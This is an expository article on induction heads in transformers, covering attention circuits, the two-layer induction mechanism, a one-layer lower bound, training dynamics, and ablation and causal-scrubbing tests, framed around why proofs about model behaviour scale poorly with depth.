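# Induction heads in transformers and the problem of scaling circuit analysis with the number of layers

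## How a transformer computes, and what it means to analyse or certify it

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If an unusual first name and surname appear in a text and the first name then appears again, the induction head raises the probability of the surname. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described such heads in models small enough to analyse by hand. An induction head needs two layers working together, which makes it the smallest well-understood computation that spans layers. Large models have many more layers (GPT-3 has 96), and for several methods of explaining a network or proving something about it, the work required grows exponentially with the number of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internals how it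 produces its outputs, therefore use the induction head as a test case, since a method that cannot be extended from one layer to two is unlikely to work on 96.

### From text to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. At each position it outputs one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the largest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

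The token at position i is represented by t_i, a column vector with a one in the row for that token and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into a shorter vector, x_i = W_E t_i, with 768 numbers in most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. This is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result. After any number of layers, the stream therefore equals the original embedding plus the sum of the layers' outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this additive form as central because it lets an analyst split the model's computation into contributions from single components. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the stream into logits. A transformer with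 no layers would compute W_U W_E t_i, so it could predict the next token only from the current one.

A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For each position a head computes three short vectors of typically 64 numbers: a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score for how relevant position j is to position i. A causal mask removes all positions after i, so that the model cannot look ahead. The softmax function then exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their total, which leaves positive weights that add up to one. These weights, A_ij, are the attention pattern. The head averages the values according to the pattern, and the matrix W_O expands the average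 back to the width of the stream:

head(x)_i = W_O W_V Σ_{j≤i} A_ij x_j, where A_ij = softmax over j of (x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / √d_head)

Here d_head is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing the scores by its square root keeps them in a moderate range. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

The formula leaves out position and normalisation. Heads need information about position as well as tokens. Elhage and colleagues added the positional information to the vectors just before W_Q and W_K, while other designs add it to the residual stream at the start. Most transformers also normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Analysts usually absorb most of this step into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a scaling factor, which is harmless for one fixed input. But the factor varies between inputs, so anyone proving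 something about all inputs has to bound the factor or choose a model without normalisation.

### Two tables for each head

The weights appear in the formula only as the products W_Q^T W_K, which determines where a head attends, and W_O W_V, which determines what information it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues used these products to represent each head of a one-layer model as two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

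The QK circuit is the table W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E. Its entry in row a and column b is the score, before scaling and softmax, that the head gives to an earlier token b when the current token is a. Only differences within a row matter, since adding the same amount to all the scores of one query doesn't change the softmax output. The OV circuit is the table W_U W_O W_V W_E. Its entry in row c and column b is how much the head would raise the logit of c as the next token if it attended only to b. A head copies if its OV table has large entries on the diagonal, because attending to a token then makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

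Elhage and colleagues write weights to the left of column vectors, and all formulas from here on follow that convention. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which proves accuracy bounds for small transformers, writes weights on the right, so the same products appear transposed. The walkthrough *Induction heads—illustrated* also writes weights on the right. It uses "QK circuit" for the product of the query and key weight matrices alone, and "full QK circuit" when the embedding is included.

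For example, suppose a head in a one-layer model has learned that "keep … in" often continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". Its QK table gives "keep" a high score when the current token is "in" or "at", and its OV table raises the output scores of both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". Because the OV table doesn't depend on the current token, the head also raises the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind and could predict them from the weights without running the model on any text, which is good evidence that the tables capture what such a head does.

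With a vocabulary of 50,000, one of these tables has 2.5 billion entries. But two thin matrices with 6.4 million numbers between them determine the whole table, because everything passes through the head's 64 dimensions. One can multiply these matrices out or reason about them as they are. The choice is a minor matter of convenience for someone reading off a few large entries, but for someone writing a proof it is one of the main decisions affecting how much computation the proof needs.

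The two tables only partly describe a head in a later layer, such as an induction head. Earlier heads have already added their outputs to the stream it reads, so its scores depend on tokens other than the two at the positions it compares.

### Why attention-only models come first

Elhage and colleagues worked mostly on transformers without MLP layers, and much of the later work on proofs has begun there as well. The attraction is a trick with the attention patterns. Run the model once and record all the patterns. Then run it again with the patterns held fixed at the recorded values. In the second run nothing non-linear is left, apart from the normalisation already set aside, and the logits are a linear function of the tokens. For a one-layer model the whole computation becomes a sum that anyone can write on one line:

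logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j≤i} A^h_ij W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

The first term gives a prediction based on the current token alone, and each head h adds its own term, so an analyst can study the terms one at a time and add up the results. The remaining difficulty is that the attention patterns A^h depend non-linearly on the input, but in the first layer the QK table completely describes the scores from which they are computed.

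An MLP layer is non-linear even when the attention patterns are fixed. At each position separately, it multiplies the stream by a matrix W_1 to get the inputs of its neurons, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix W_2 to write the result back. There are usually four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With ReLU, the simplest such function, a neuron passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Elhage and colleagues concluded that analysing these layers would require finding out what the individual neurons represent, and reported little success. Barez and colleagues describe how many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

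Non-linearities are also an obstacle to proofs. Jason Gross, the lead author of *Compact Proofs*, said on episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that multiplying out the matrices of a head is feasible even in a large model. But when there are non-linearities between the matrices, one has to consider all the ways they might interact, and the work can be equivalent to running the model on every input.

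Results on attention-only models are limited evidence about standard transformers, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of their parameters. Many attention heads also read MLP outputs, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that less than a third of the parameters can be understood without accounting for the MLPs. They started with attention-only models anyway, arguing that large models also contain circuits, such as induction heads, that are made up mainly of attention heads.

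### Describing, testing and certifying

People who say that they understand part of a network may have any of three quite different things in hand.

One way to analyse a transformer is to describe how it computes, usually by naming a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of some of its components, or some of the concepts it represents, and the connections through which information flows between them. For example, "this head attends to the previous token, and that head uses the result to find a match" describes a circuit. A description can be correct and still leave out other routes to the same behaviour, and a reader can't tell from the description alone whether it does.

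Another is an experimental test, most often by ablation. The experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. If the description is right, only ablating the components it names should impair that behaviour. Gross and colleagues, for example, trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers, and their description of how the models worked gave no role to the order of the numbers. When they set to zero the part of the attention scores that depends on the position of the attended number, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, which is consistent with their description.

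An ablation usually runs on a sample of inputs and reports an average, so it can miss a rare input on which the discarded part does harm. It can also mislead when two components do the same job, because removing either one alone changes little. Barez and colleagues argue that verifying that a model lacks a capability requires mechanistic analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. That seems right about behavioural tests, but a circuit backed by ablations on a sample can't establish that a capability is absent either, because it covers only what the analyst looked for on the inputs the analyst tried.

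A certificate closes that gap for a stated set of inputs. In the scheme of Gross and colleagues, it consists of a computation that takes in the model's weights and returns a number, and a pen-and-paper proof that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true average score over those inputs. Running the computation on a particular model therefore gives a proven lower bound on its score. A bound of 0.9 on accuracy means that the model correctly answers at least 90 per cent of all the inputs in the set, not just of a sample. The model may still get some inputs wrong. Gross told Filan that the same strategy adapts easily to other weightings, including ones that count certain failures very heavily, though the resulting bound may be much weaker.

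Gross and colleagues call a proof a "pessimal ablation". An ordinary ablation replaces the part that the description leaves unexplained with something neutral, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst values that part could take on any input in question. A description can therefore pass every experimental test and still give a poor certificate. In the example above, the position terms are small and zeroing them did not hurt performance, but because they are not exactly zero, the proofs had to assume the least favourable order of the numbers.

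### What depth has to do with the cost

The most obvious way to certify a model's accuracy is to run it on every input and count the correct answers, which requires no understanding of how the model works. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and Gross told Filan that running them all takes a minute or a minute and a half. For twenty numbers, he compared the time required to that of training GPT-4. Each additional token multiplies the number of inputs by the size of the vocabulary, so the compute required grows exponentially with the length of the input.

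Checking a model by running it on every input takes time roughly proportional to the number of layers, not exponential in it, because doubling the number of same-sized layers roughly doubles the time for each input. Depth becomes a problem when someone tries to avoid this exhaustive check by expanding the model into readable terms, treating many inputs as one case, or replacing a complicated part with a simple approximation and an allowance for error. Gross listed "Suppress exponential in # layers" as an open problem in the slides for an October 2024 talk, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), and gave induction heads as the toy model for it.

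The computation needed to run a transformer grows in proportion to its number of layers, but the work needed to explain or certify it can grow exponentially. Each added layer can multiply the number of paths from input to output that an explanation has to cover, the number of cases that a proof has to distinguish, and the size of the error bound that the proof carries forward.

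## The induction circuit in a two-layer model

In the two-layer attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, one first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token. Several second-layer heads, called induction heads, use this head's output to continue repeated text. The previous-token head and the induction heads together form the induction circuit.

### One short text, position by position

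In the example text A B C A, the letters stand for three different tokens. The expected next token is B, because B followed A the first time. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, every text began with a special start token, so the positions are 0 (start), 1 (A), 2 (B), 3 (C) and 4 (A again).

Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position holds only the embedding of the token there. Position 2 holds the embedding of B, which doesn't indicate that this B came after an A.

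In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. Position 2 now holds the information that its own token is B and that the previous token was A. Position 3 also holds the information that its previous token was B, and position 4 that its previous token was C. Position 0 has no previous token, but attention weights must sum to one, so the head attends to the start token itself there. This does no harm because the start token never appears again.

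In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the records of predecessors. Only the key at position 2 matches, so most of the attention goes there. The head's OV circuit then reads the token at position 2, which is B, and raises the logit of B. The record at position 4 does not affect this prediction, but if C appeared again later, the head would use that record to attend to position 4 and predict A.

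When the current token has not occurred before, as with C at position 3, no key matches. Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads then attend to the start token and do nothing. They also ran the model on a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, although statistics about which words usually follow others don't help with random text.

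If A has occurred several times, several keys match and the head averages over them. After three occurrences of A B and one of A D, about three quarters of its attention goes to the Bs and one quarter to the D. To pick out only the latest occurrence, the head must also weight recent positions more heavily. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of explicit constructions, notes that the induction head has several variants, each with a slightly different solution.

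### How one head's output enters another head

An earlier head's output can enter a later head's keys (K-composition), queries (Q-composition), and values (V-composition). The induction circuit uses K-composition, as one can see by writing out the attention scores.

Let P = W_O W_V be the OV matrix of the previous-token head, and ignore all other heads in the first layer. After that layer, the stream at position j is W_E t_j + P W_E t_{j−1}, the current token plus the record of its predecessor. Let M = W_Q^T W_K be the matrix that determines where the second-layer head attends. Its score for position j, seen from position i, is the product of the stream at i, M, and the stream at j. Since each stream is a sum of two parts, the score is a sum of four terms:

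| Term in the score | What it compares | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| (W_E t_i)^T M W_E t_j | token at i with token at j | none |
| (W_E t_i)^T M P W_E t_{j−1} | token at i with predecessor of j | K |
| (P W_E t_{i−1})^T M W_E t_j | predecessor of i with token at j | Q |
| (P W_E t_{i−1})^T M P W_E t_{j−1} | predecessor of i with predecessor of j | Q and K |

A one-layer model has only the term without composition. In an induction head, the K-composition term dominates. The table W_E^T M P W_E has large entries on its diagonal, so the score is high when the token before position j matches the token at position i.

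V-composition changes what the later head moves, through the product of the two heads' OV matrices, but not where it attends. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. V-composition wouldn't help in the example, because the later head would pick up the record of A from position 2 instead of the B.

Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly two heads compose by taking the size of the product of the relevant matrices (M P for K-composition), dividing it by the sizes of the two factors, and subtracting the value expected for random matrices. Their first plot for this model showed substantial composition only between the previous-token head and the induction heads, and only through the keys. They later found a bug in the library used to make the plot. The corrected version still shows the K-composition, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a first-layer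 head that attends to the last several tokens. In other two-layer models, they saw a head that attends a bit further back than one token, presumably so that an induction head can match more than the current token. The two-head circuit is therefore the minimal version, and trained models often have a more complicated one.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the account against the weights. If a table mostly matches tokens with themselves, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, because a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both the K-composition term and the OV circuit. This is good evidence because it concerns the sign of the effect, which composition scores don't measure. It isn't proof, as they point out, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues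 and still lower the score of some tokens for themselves.

Another version uses Q-composition on positions. It requires a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream, so that heads can copy them. In the first layer, a head at position 4 attends to the earlier position with the same token, position 1, and copies that position's vector. The head also needs some preference against attending to position 4 itself, which holds the same token. The stream at position 4 now contains the position vector of the earlier A. The second-layer head turns this into a query for the next position, attends to position 2 and copies B. If the position vectors consist of sines and cosines, moving one step forward is a rotation, which the matrix M can carry out. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied couldn't use this version because they keep positions out of the stream. Models with rotary attention,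 a popular design, can't use it for the same reason.

### How large the scores have to be

Softmax never returns a weight of exactly zero, so an induction head always attends a little to the wrong positions.

Suppose the stream consists of three separate blocks of numbers, for the current token, its predecessor and the output, each with one entry per token in the vocabulary. At position 2, the first block has a one in the entry for B, and an ideal previous-token head adds a one to the second block in the entry for A. The induction head scores each other position by taking the dot product of the first block at its own position and the second block at that other position, then multiplying by 6. The score is 6 at positions whose predecessor matches the token at the induction head's own position, and 0 everywhere else.

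Now put five more tokens, D to H, between C and the second A. The head has ten positions to attend to, counting the start token and the second A itself. One of them has a score of 6 and nine have a score of 0:

attention on B = e^6 / (e^6 + 9) = 403.4 / 412.4 ≈ 0.98

Each of the other nine positions gets an attention weight of about 0.0024. If the OV circuit copies the first block into the output block with a factor of 10, the logit of B rises by 9.8, the logit of A by 0.05 (because A occupies two of the other positions), and the logit of every other token in the text by 0.02, so B leads by about 9.7. A certificate would require proving such a lead for every text in question, which is much harder than computing it for one.

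The result depends heavily on the length of the text. With 2,048 positions, the context size of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a score of 6 puts only 0.16 of the attention on the right position. Raising that to 0.98 again would require a score of 11.4. The score needed grows with the logarithm of the number of positions.

The induction head's attention also depends on how well the first layer works. Suppose the previous-token head puts 0.9 of its attention on the preceding token and 0.1 on the current one. The score at B falls to 5.4, and both As get a score of 0.6, because each now has a faint record of itself. Attention on the right position falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, but the odds of the right position against all the others fall by more than half, from 45:1 to 21:1, because the second layer's softmax exponentiates the first layer's error.

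### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 can depend only on B and on the position. It contains no information about the A before it, so a head at the second A can't use it to identify B as the token to copy. A large enough one-layer model could still solve the task by copying the whole text into the last position and computing the answer there. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a much smaller one-layer model can't solve it.

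The task is to output, at every position of a text of length n, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Let h be the number of heads, m the width of the vectors and p the number of bits with which the model stores each number. Any one-layer transformer that always gets the task right has hmp = Ω(n), meaning the product grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant width and a number of bits proportional to log n, provided that the vocabulary is no larger than n, so the product it needs is exponentially smaller.

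The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, f_1 to f_k, and Bob has an index i*. Alice may send Bob one message, after which Bob has to name the bit f_{i*}. Since Alice doesn't know the index, she has to send at least k bits. Now arrange their data as a text of length n = 2k + 1:

e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

Bob sets e_{i*} to "?" and all his other entries to 0. The sequence then contains exactly one "?" before the final one, and f_{i*} comes directly after it, so a model that solves the task outputs f_{i*} at the end.

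In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. The weight and value at a position depend only on the token there and on the final "?", which both players know. Alice can therefore compute her positions' contribution without Bob's input. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. Bob adds his own contribution and finishes the computation. The message is hmp bits long, up to a constant factor, and must be at least k bits long, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to n.

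This argument fails with two layers, because a previous-token head in the first layer copies Bob's e_i into the residual stream at Alice's f_i, so Alice can't compute her share of the second layer without knowing Bob's entries. Adding an MLP to a one-layer model would not help, since Sanford and colleagues already allow arbitrary functions at each position before and after the attention step.

The theorem concerns how the required model size grows with text length, and it doesn't rule out one-layer models of ordinary size on ordinary texts. Twelve heads, a width of 768 and 16 bits multiply to about 147,000, far more than 2,048 positions. The evidence that such models fail in practice is experimental. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on texts in which each trigger token always had the same successor within a text but a different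 one in each new text. When the triggers were the same in all texts, two-layer models predicted a successor with over 99 per cent accuracy once it had appeared in the text, and one-layer models with about 55 per cent.

One layer is also enough if the architecture is changed, usually by shifting the keys by one position. The head then computes the score for position j from the token at j − 1, but still copies the token at j. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, point out that this is equivalent to a two-layer model whose first layer is frozen as a perfect previous-token head. The shifted-key model doesn't contradict the theorem, because the weight at each of Alice's positions now depends on the token just before it, which belongs to Bob, so she can't compute her share alone. Shifted keys are useful for studying the matching step in isolation, but they tell us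 little about depth, because the previous-token step is built in and the matching step never receives imperfect output from a first layer.

### Two tokens in one vector

After the first layer, the vector at position 2 is the sum of an embedding for B and a record of A. The induction head has to use the A for its key and the B for its value without mixing them up. The numerical example kept them in separate blocks. A stream with 768 dimensions doesn't have room for even one separate entry for each of 50,000 tokens, and separate blocks would need two.

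The previous-token head's OV matrix maps the embedding of A to a vector in a different direction before adding it to the residual stream, so A as a predecessor is distinguishable from A as the current token. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on lists of item-label pairs, followed by an item whose label the model had to supply. They found that only four subspaces of the residual stream can become active. One holds the original embeddings, one holds what the first head writes, one holds what the second head writes when it copies original embeddings, and one holds what the second head writes when it copies the first head's output. When they expressed the weights in these coordinates, each layer had a single strong diagonal or subdiagonal, plus noise that they attribute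 to the random starting weights and the randomness of training.

Bietti and colleagues explain why so much fits into one vector. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen vectors of length one are nearly perpendicular to each other. A matrix can therefore store many pairs of vectors at once, as a sum of one product per pair. For the second layer's matching step, the sum is

M = Σ_k w_k (P w_k)^T

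where w_k is the embedding of token k and P w_k is its record as a predecessor. With a query for A, this matrix returns a score of about 1 at a position with a record of A, and about 0 at the others. The products of unrelated vectors are not exactly zero. They are typically around 1/√d in a stream of width d, which is 0.09 for the width of 128 that Bietti and colleagues used and 0.04 for a width of 768.

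With the matches scaled up to 6, each unwanted pairing at width 768 adds a stray score of about 0.2, either positive or negative. A large vocabulary produces a great many such pairings. They mostly cancel in practice, but a worst-case proof can't rely on that.

Another limit of the additive format is that a matrix can't turn "A followed by B" into something new that is unrelated to A and B, because applying a matrix to the sum of two vectors gives the sum of its outputs for each. That would take a non-linear step, such as an MLP. The induction circuit doesn't need one because it never uses the pair as a unit.

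In the theoretical part of their work, Muşat and colleagues eliminate interference by using a simplified model that places each layer's output next to the existing stream instead of adding it. If an item has D dimensions, the stream starts with 2D (D for the item and D for its position) and grows to 4D after the first layer and 8D after the second. This complete separation makes the model easy to reason about, but L layers with one head each multiply the width by 2^L. An ordinary transformer keeps the same width throughout, with some overlap between the information in its stream.

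### How the circuit forms in training

The circuit is useful only when all its parts are in place, so it isn't obvious how gradual training can produce it. The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, and each head seems useless without the other.

Bietti and colleagues studied this in a simplified two-layer model, with the embeddings and several other matrices frozen at random values. They trained only three matrices: the one that determines where the first layer attends, the one that determines where the second layer attends, and the second layer's output matrix. They then froze some of these three for the first 300 steps of training to see which could be learned without the others.

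The output matrix was learned correctly on its own. Neither attention matrix was learned until the output matrix was in place, and the second layer's attention was easier to learn before the first layer's than after it. Learning starts at the output and works back towards the input. At first each head attends to all tokens equally, but the right answer is always somewhere in the text, so copying everything is slightly better than copying nothing. Once copying works, attending to the right token improves the predictions, and once matching works, clean records of predecessors improve them further. Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps are enough in a simplified setting, one for each matrix in this order. Their proof assumes unlimited data and changes one matrix at a time, while ordinary training changes them all together.

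Muşat and colleagues derived rates from this account. Their model has 28D² parameters, but they proved that training keeps those parameters within a 19-dimensional subspace, however large D is. The proof uses symmetry. They assume that the weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Rotating all the items, for example, then leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. These symmetries restrict each block of the weights to zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity and one fixed matrix that links an item's position to that of its label. Together, the blocks have 19 free coefficients.

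Only three of these 19 numbers became large in the experiments. One makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does. Another makes the final item attend to the label whose record matches it, and the third copies that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in much the same way but slightly sooner. The restriction to 19 dimensions has been proved, but the reduction to three has only been observed in experiments.

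For the three-number model they also proved how long the circuit takes to form. With N pairs in the context, the copying number passes one half first, after a time proportional to N. The matching number and then the previous-token number follow, each after a time proportional to N². Bietti and colleagues found the same backward order. The time grows as N² because two weak signals multiply. Before any attention has formed, the right label makes up only about 1/N of what the second layer copies, and the record of the right item makes up only about 1/N of what the first layer writes. Doubling the context therefore makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof also assumes, among other things, that all input vectors are exactly perpendicular and that the answer is always in the last pair.

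The quadratic law doesn't hold for every task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probabilities of moving between states differed from chain to chain, and the model had to infer them from the sequence. The model first learned to predict from how often each state had occurred, then switched abruptly to an induction head.

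Gibson and colleagues reduced this switch to two numbers, the strength of the previous-token attention and the strength of the matching. Training pushes both slightly in the right direction from the start. For instance, a state that often follows the current one tends to have the current state among its predecessors, so even a crude average over earlier positions contains a faint trace of the match. These traces add up over the whole sequence, and in the reduced model the time to form the circuit is proportional to N/log N, where N is the sequence length. The researchers confirmed this in simulations of the reduced model and of a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. They also removed the push on the previous-token attention by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence at random. The strength of that attention then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion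 to it, as the theory predicts.

N/log N grows far more slowly than N². A likely reason is that each of the ten states appears many times in a sequence, whereas each item in Muşat and colleagues' task appears in only one pair. The time an induction head takes to form would then depend on how much repetition the data contain, not only on context length. Results on real language data fit this loosely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that a simple equation in batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. It also reports that their formation is strongly affected by how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur and how reliably one token follows the other.

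Induction heads don't always form or last. When Gibson and colleagues trained models on fewer than about 94 different chains, the models memorised the chains and never developed the circuit. With between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, the models developed the circuit but later switched to memorising.

Gonon and colleagues designed a task with nothing to memorise. The context is a sequence of random vectors. The final vector is correlated with an earlier one, and the model has to output the vector that came after that earlier one. They trained transformers with 2 to 32 layers on contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Every model that solved the task had strong previous-token and induction heads, which appeared at the same time as a sudden drop in the loss.

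They also studied how the matching step changes after that, in a one-layer model with shifted keys. If training drives the loss to zero and some technical conditions hold, the matching weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to the one that best separates the right position from the others. But the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling the gap between the right score and the next best requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The attention on the right position approaches one but never reaches it, however long training lasts.

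## Tests of the induction account in small and large models

The two-head circuit explains how a small model can continue repeated text, but researchers disagree about how much else it explains. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. The paper defines in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions later in a text, and it counts heads that match similar tokens, as well as identical ones, as induction heads. Its evidence is strong for small models without MLPs and weaker for larger models.

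### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. The small models had 1 to 6 layers, with or without MLPs. The full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. A few others had a modified attention mechanism.

Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads from the weights, but this wasn't feasible in large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head as one that scores high on both prefix matching and copying when the model is given a repeated sequence of random tokens. The prefix-matching score is the average share of the head's attention that goes to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

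"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as a model's average loss at the 50th token of a text minus its average loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 at first, jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there, whatever the size of the model. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability of the right token is typically about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

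Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text. An induction head would cause both changes.

The coincidence in time doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. The timing is also less precise for the full-scale models, which have about 15 snapshots across training, compared with 200 for the small models.

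They also intervened. In the modified models, each key was a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions, in a proportion that the model learned:

k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a trainable number for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Like the shifted keys discussed earlier, this lets a head match on the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models with this change went through the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models went through it sooner than they do without the change. Being able to match on the preceding token is therefore enough to produce the improvement, though large models may also have other mechanisms.

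The best evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablation is a sound way to measure each head's share in these models because, with the attention patterns held fixed, the heads' contributions to the logits add up. In models with MLPs, the effect of one head can depend on what others do. Olsson and colleagues therefore regarded their ablations in small models with MLPs as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, so the same claim about large models rests on correlation.

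"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" estimates that the compute needed to ablate every head once grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, which is faster than linear but far slower than exponential. But ablating one head at a time can miss a head's role if another head does the same job. The 40-layer model has 1,600 heads, which make about 1.28 million pairs, and testing larger groups would take far more runs.

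Some of the deeper models contained heads that don't fit the account. In the six-layer attention-only model, ablating one head that wasn't an induction head had an effect similar to undoing the sudden change. Some full-scale models with more than 16 layers had a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

### Replacing the heads with ideal ones

Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, alongside their paper. Scherlis worked with two-layer attention-only models and replaced a head's attention scores with those it should have under the two-head account. If the account is right, this should damage the model much less than ablating the head.

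For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference that ablation caused. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65 per cent. Letting the head also match two tokens in a row, so that it predicts C after A B if A B C occurred earlier, recovered a further 10 per cent. That leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a model with only two layers.

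### Causal scrubbing

Scherlis idealised one head at a time and left its other inputs intact. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a way to test a whole explanation. Any explanation of a behaviour implies that some of the values inside the model don't matter for it, so replacing those values with values from an unrelated text should leave the behaviour unchanged. For the induction heads, the procedure was:

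1. Rewrite the model so that the queries, keys and values of the induction heads can each receive separate inputs, without changing what the model computes.
2. Pair every text with another text.
3. Feed the original text into the routes that the explanation says matter, and the other text into all the remaining routes to the induction heads.
4. Measure the loss, and compare it with the loss of the intact model and with the loss when the induction heads see only the other text.

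*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two second-layer heads looked like induction heads and one first-layer head like a previous-token head. The tests covered only predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to help there. The loss was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the induction heads received only the other text as input. An explanation's score is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that it closes.

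They began with the standard two-head account. Scrubbing every route that it leaves out recovered only 35 per cent. They then refined the account in several steps:

| What the induction heads use, according to the explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, but only their typical attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
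| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, with three first-layer heads treated in the queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

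The explanation that recovered 91 per cent is not the best one, because it leaves four heads intact, so anything they do counts as explained. The next explanation is more specific about three of them. These heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Since they are in the first layer, they read the same embedding at each copy, so they output much the same as if they had attended only to the current token. The final refinement allows for cases where the previous-token head doesn't simply attend to the previous token, for example around quotation marks and after "a" or "an".

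Scherlis recovered 99 per cent of the loss with an ideal previous-token head, while scrubbing recovered 79 per cent with keys taken only from a previous-token head. The tests measure different things. Scherlis left the other inputs to the induction head in place, whereas scrubbing removed them from the keys. Scrubbing also took the previous-token head's attention from another text, in which the head might have attended elsewhere at that position.

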